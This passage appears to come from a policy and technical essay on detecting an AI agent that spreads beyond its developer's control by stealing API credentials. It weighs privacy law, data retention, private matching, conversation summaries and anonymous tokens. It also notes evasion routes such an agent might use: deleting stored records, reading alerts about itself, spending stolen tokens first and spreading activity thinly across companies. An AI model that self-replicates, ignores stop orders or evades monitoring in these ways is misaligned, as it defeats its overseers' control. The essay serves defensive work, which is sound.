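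A company will find it harder to show that monitoring everyone is proportionate if its only reason is a spreading agent that it may never see. Its case is stronger if the same search also catches ordinary thieves, who are common. Sharing records with another company needs its own justification. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court accepted that pseudonymized data aren't always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. That may not help here, because companies often match records to find the customers they have in common.

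The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its Stored Communications Act protects the content of communications more strictly than records about them. Covered services can share those records with other private companies, but the Act restricts sharing them with the government. Government agencies can use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, to get a subscriber's name, session times, network addresses and means of payment. These are many of the fields a detector would use. It isn't settled whether the Act covers every model provider. California gives its residents a right to have companies delete their data, except data needed for security.

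The same search of one company's own logs could therefore be lawful in both places, but American law makes it easier to pool the records.

### Customers who forbid retention

Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after it has answered. These agreements still leave room for credential monitoring, because the provider has to check each key and total its usage for billing. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which check exchanges for prohibited uses, and may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years.

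The provider loses the ability to compare the text of different sessions. It can't go back and search for a planted code, as Chocron and colleagues propose, or notice that 40 accounts are following the same instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers with these agreements. Many businesses objected, as Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and the company announced an alternative in September.

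Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a customer can store prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a moving window of this traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

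OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system that looks for patterns across related requests, including an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more.

Both designs suit a runaway agent, because the agent's owner receives the details and will probably want to stop it. They have two weaknesses against a spreading agent. The system might need to compare different customers' stored data to link thefts from unrelated companies, but neither announcement explains whether it can. An agent that gained administrator rights in the customer's cloud might also be able to delete the stored records or read the alerts about itself. The provider should therefore keep its own usage records, even if it never stores a prompt.

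### Comparing lists without handing them over

With private matching, two companies can each learn which credentials are on both their lists, but little else about each other's records. This would let them routinely make the kind of comparison that connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations in July.

For API keys, a simple method may be enough. Each company runs its keys through a hash function, which turns each key into a fixed-length code that is impractical to reverse, and the companies compare the codes. Nobody can realistically guess a long random key, so a code without a match reveals almost nothing. Hashing protects network addresses less well, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type (IPv4), and a company could hash them all and look up every code it received.

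A stronger method adds a secret number at each company. If *h* is an item in hashed form, and the companies' secrets are *a* and *b*:

1. The first company computes *h*ᵃ for each of its items and sends the results.
2. The second company raises these to its own secret, which gives *h*ᵃᵇ, and returns them in the same order. It also sends *h*ᵇ for each of its own items.
3. The first company raises the second company's items to *a*. Any item on both lists now has the same value, because (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ.

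(The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which it is impractical to recover *h* from *h*ᵃ.) The first company learns which of its items match and how long the other list is.

Google has used a version of this for passwords. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman et al., 2019) describes a browser extension that checked logins against more than 4 billion leaked usernames and passwords without revealing the password to Google or giving the user a readable copy of the list. Among nearly 670,000 users, 1.5% of logins involved a leaked password.

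The extension revealed a short piece of a hash so that each search covered roughly 60,000 entries instead of the whole list. Such shortcuts can leak information. In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019), Li, Pal and colleagues studied services that received a piece of the password's own hash. In some settings, knowing that piece made an attacker's guesses 12 times as effective.

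Private matching finds only exact matches. If an agent holds a different key at each company, the keys won't match, and the companies would have to compare payment cards, IP addresses or client fingerprints instead. A VPN's IP address would then match for thousands of harmless people. The method protects only customers who don't match, so it protects people who share a network with strangers least. A dishonest company could also add guesses to its list to find out who the other company's customers are, so both companies would need to limit the number of items and record each comparison.

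### Summaries instead of individual records

A provider can also look for patterns without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to summarize each conversation, groups similar ones and describes each group without private details. It leaves out groups below a minimum size. In one case, it revealed a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

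A similar system could group usage records and report, for example, that many new accounts with the same unusual client had appeared in one region. Requiring a minimum group size protects privacy but delays the warning. If the system reported only groups of at least 100 credentials, an agent that doubled every 12 hours would go unreported for about 32 hours after reaching 16 credentials. In the earlier example, that would cut the lead time from 72 hours to 40.

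Revoking a credential also requires linking the group to actual accounts. Anthropic allows this for safety investigations, with restricted access. Summaries can also leak private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract it from this kind of output. Summaries are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for avoiding individual records altogether.

### Anonymous tokens remove the links

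Anonymous rate-limited tokens go further, because they let a service limit how much somebody uses it without knowing who that person is. Here, a token is a single-use pass:

1. The user's software picks a long random number and disguises it.
2. The issuer checks that the user is still within the limit, for example 100 tokens an hour, and signs the disguised number.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves the original number with a valid signature.
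4. The service checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

The issuer never saw the original number, so it can't tell whose token the service received, even if the issuer and the service compare records. Mozilla (2026) reports that Apple devices have used such tokens since 2022, but objects that the tokens depend on the manufacturer controlling the device.

For detecting spread, the problem is that a service can't tell whether two requests came from the same user:

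| Task | With an ordinary API key | With anonymous one-time tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice a new origin | Compare with the key's past use | No past use to compare with |
| Measure one user's growth | Count requests by key | The limit holds, but the count is hidden |
| Link many accounts | Address, client, payment and timing | Sign-up details, or address and client at the time of use |
| Notice a copy | Unusual origin or overlapping use | Two attempts to spend one token |
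| Cut off access | Revoke the key | Stop issuing tokens, but unspent ones still work |

Suppose each user may make 10,000 requests a day and each copy of an agent needs 1,000. One user's allowance supports ten copies, so an agent with 1,024 copies needs 103 allowances. The limit is useful because it forces the agent to obtain more allowances. But if the service handles a billion requests a day, the agent adds only about 0.1%, and the tokens don't show that its requests belong together.

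Rescorla and Barnes (2026) accept this tradeoff in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft standard for automated web clients. Their system supports rate limits, but not lists of banned clients or audits of a client's behavior. They acknowledge that patterns of misuse become harder to detect, and that a client could obtain several credentials if registration is cheap. Registration would then be the best place to look for a spreading agent, because the issuer still knows who is applying. This works better against an agent that opens 103 accounts than against one that steals 103 allowances from existing users.

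The copying signal in the table may be more useful in that case. If an agent copies a user's unspent tokens and both try to spend them, the service refuses the second attempt each time. The repeated attempt is evidence of copying but doesn't reveal whose token it was. Ordinary software may also resend a token after a lost connection, so the service would have to allow for some repeats. An agent that spends the tokens before the user does will still get its requests through.

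Newer designs give the service back some control. In one that Cloudflare describes, the user holds a credential with a balance of credits. The service deducts some with each request and returns a new credential for the rest, without seeing who the user is. It can deduct more credits for suspicious requests, or refuse to return a credential. Each credential allows only one exchange at a time. If the service returned the new credential only after the model had answered, copies of an agent that shared a credential would have to take turns. A large customer running 600 sessions at once would need many credentials or a design that allows parallel requests.

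Computing time is not the main obstacle. Cloudflare measured about 0.16 milliseconds of server time per request for issuing and checking simple tokens. The design with a balance takes about 1.8 milliseconds, a small fraction of the several seconds a model request lasts.

Porcelli suggests a compromise in which each person has one pseudonym per website for a limited period. An API provider could then measure the growth of each pseudonym's activity, but two providers couldn't tell that they were dealing with the same person, so they couldn't pool their data. Most detection by a single company would still work. Porcelli bases the pseudonym on a government identity document, so an agent couldn't create more of them, though it could rent them from people. The components this requires are not yet ready to deploy.

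### Is the monitoring proportionate?

The case against broad monitoring is that it would certainly and continuously expose ordinary users, while nobody has confirmed an agent spreading outside its developer's control. Records collected for one purpose also tend to be used for others. Goemans and colleagues, who are sympathetic to monitoring, question whether it would be legally and commercially feasible for cloud platforms to inspect customers' content on the scale required, even with privacy-preserving techniques.

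Supporters can answer that providers already keep many of these records to send bills and stop fraud, which is common, unlike spreading agents. Anthropic also argues that it can't easily detect the theft of customers' credentials without monitoring traffic, or detect misuse spread over many accounts without storing data for a while. If a provider already checks its logs for stolen keys, adding a rule to look for a growing group of them exposes people to little extra harm.

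That answer is convincing for searches within one company's existing usage records. It is weaker for practices that fraud detection doesn't need, such as keeping detailed records for years or pooling them across companies. A fraud team can also concentrate on new accounts and unpaid bills, while a runaway agent could start in the account of a hospital that has been an honest customer for ten years.

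A company could reserve the more intrusive steps for credentials that look suspicious. In the earlier example, 272 credentials remained after the second check, 200 of them harmless. Keeping only those records for longer, and privately matching only those credentials with other companies' lists, would spare nearly all of the 10 million. But this relies on one company seeing enough to become suspicious. An agent that spread its activity thinly over ten companies might never give any of them a reason to compare lists.
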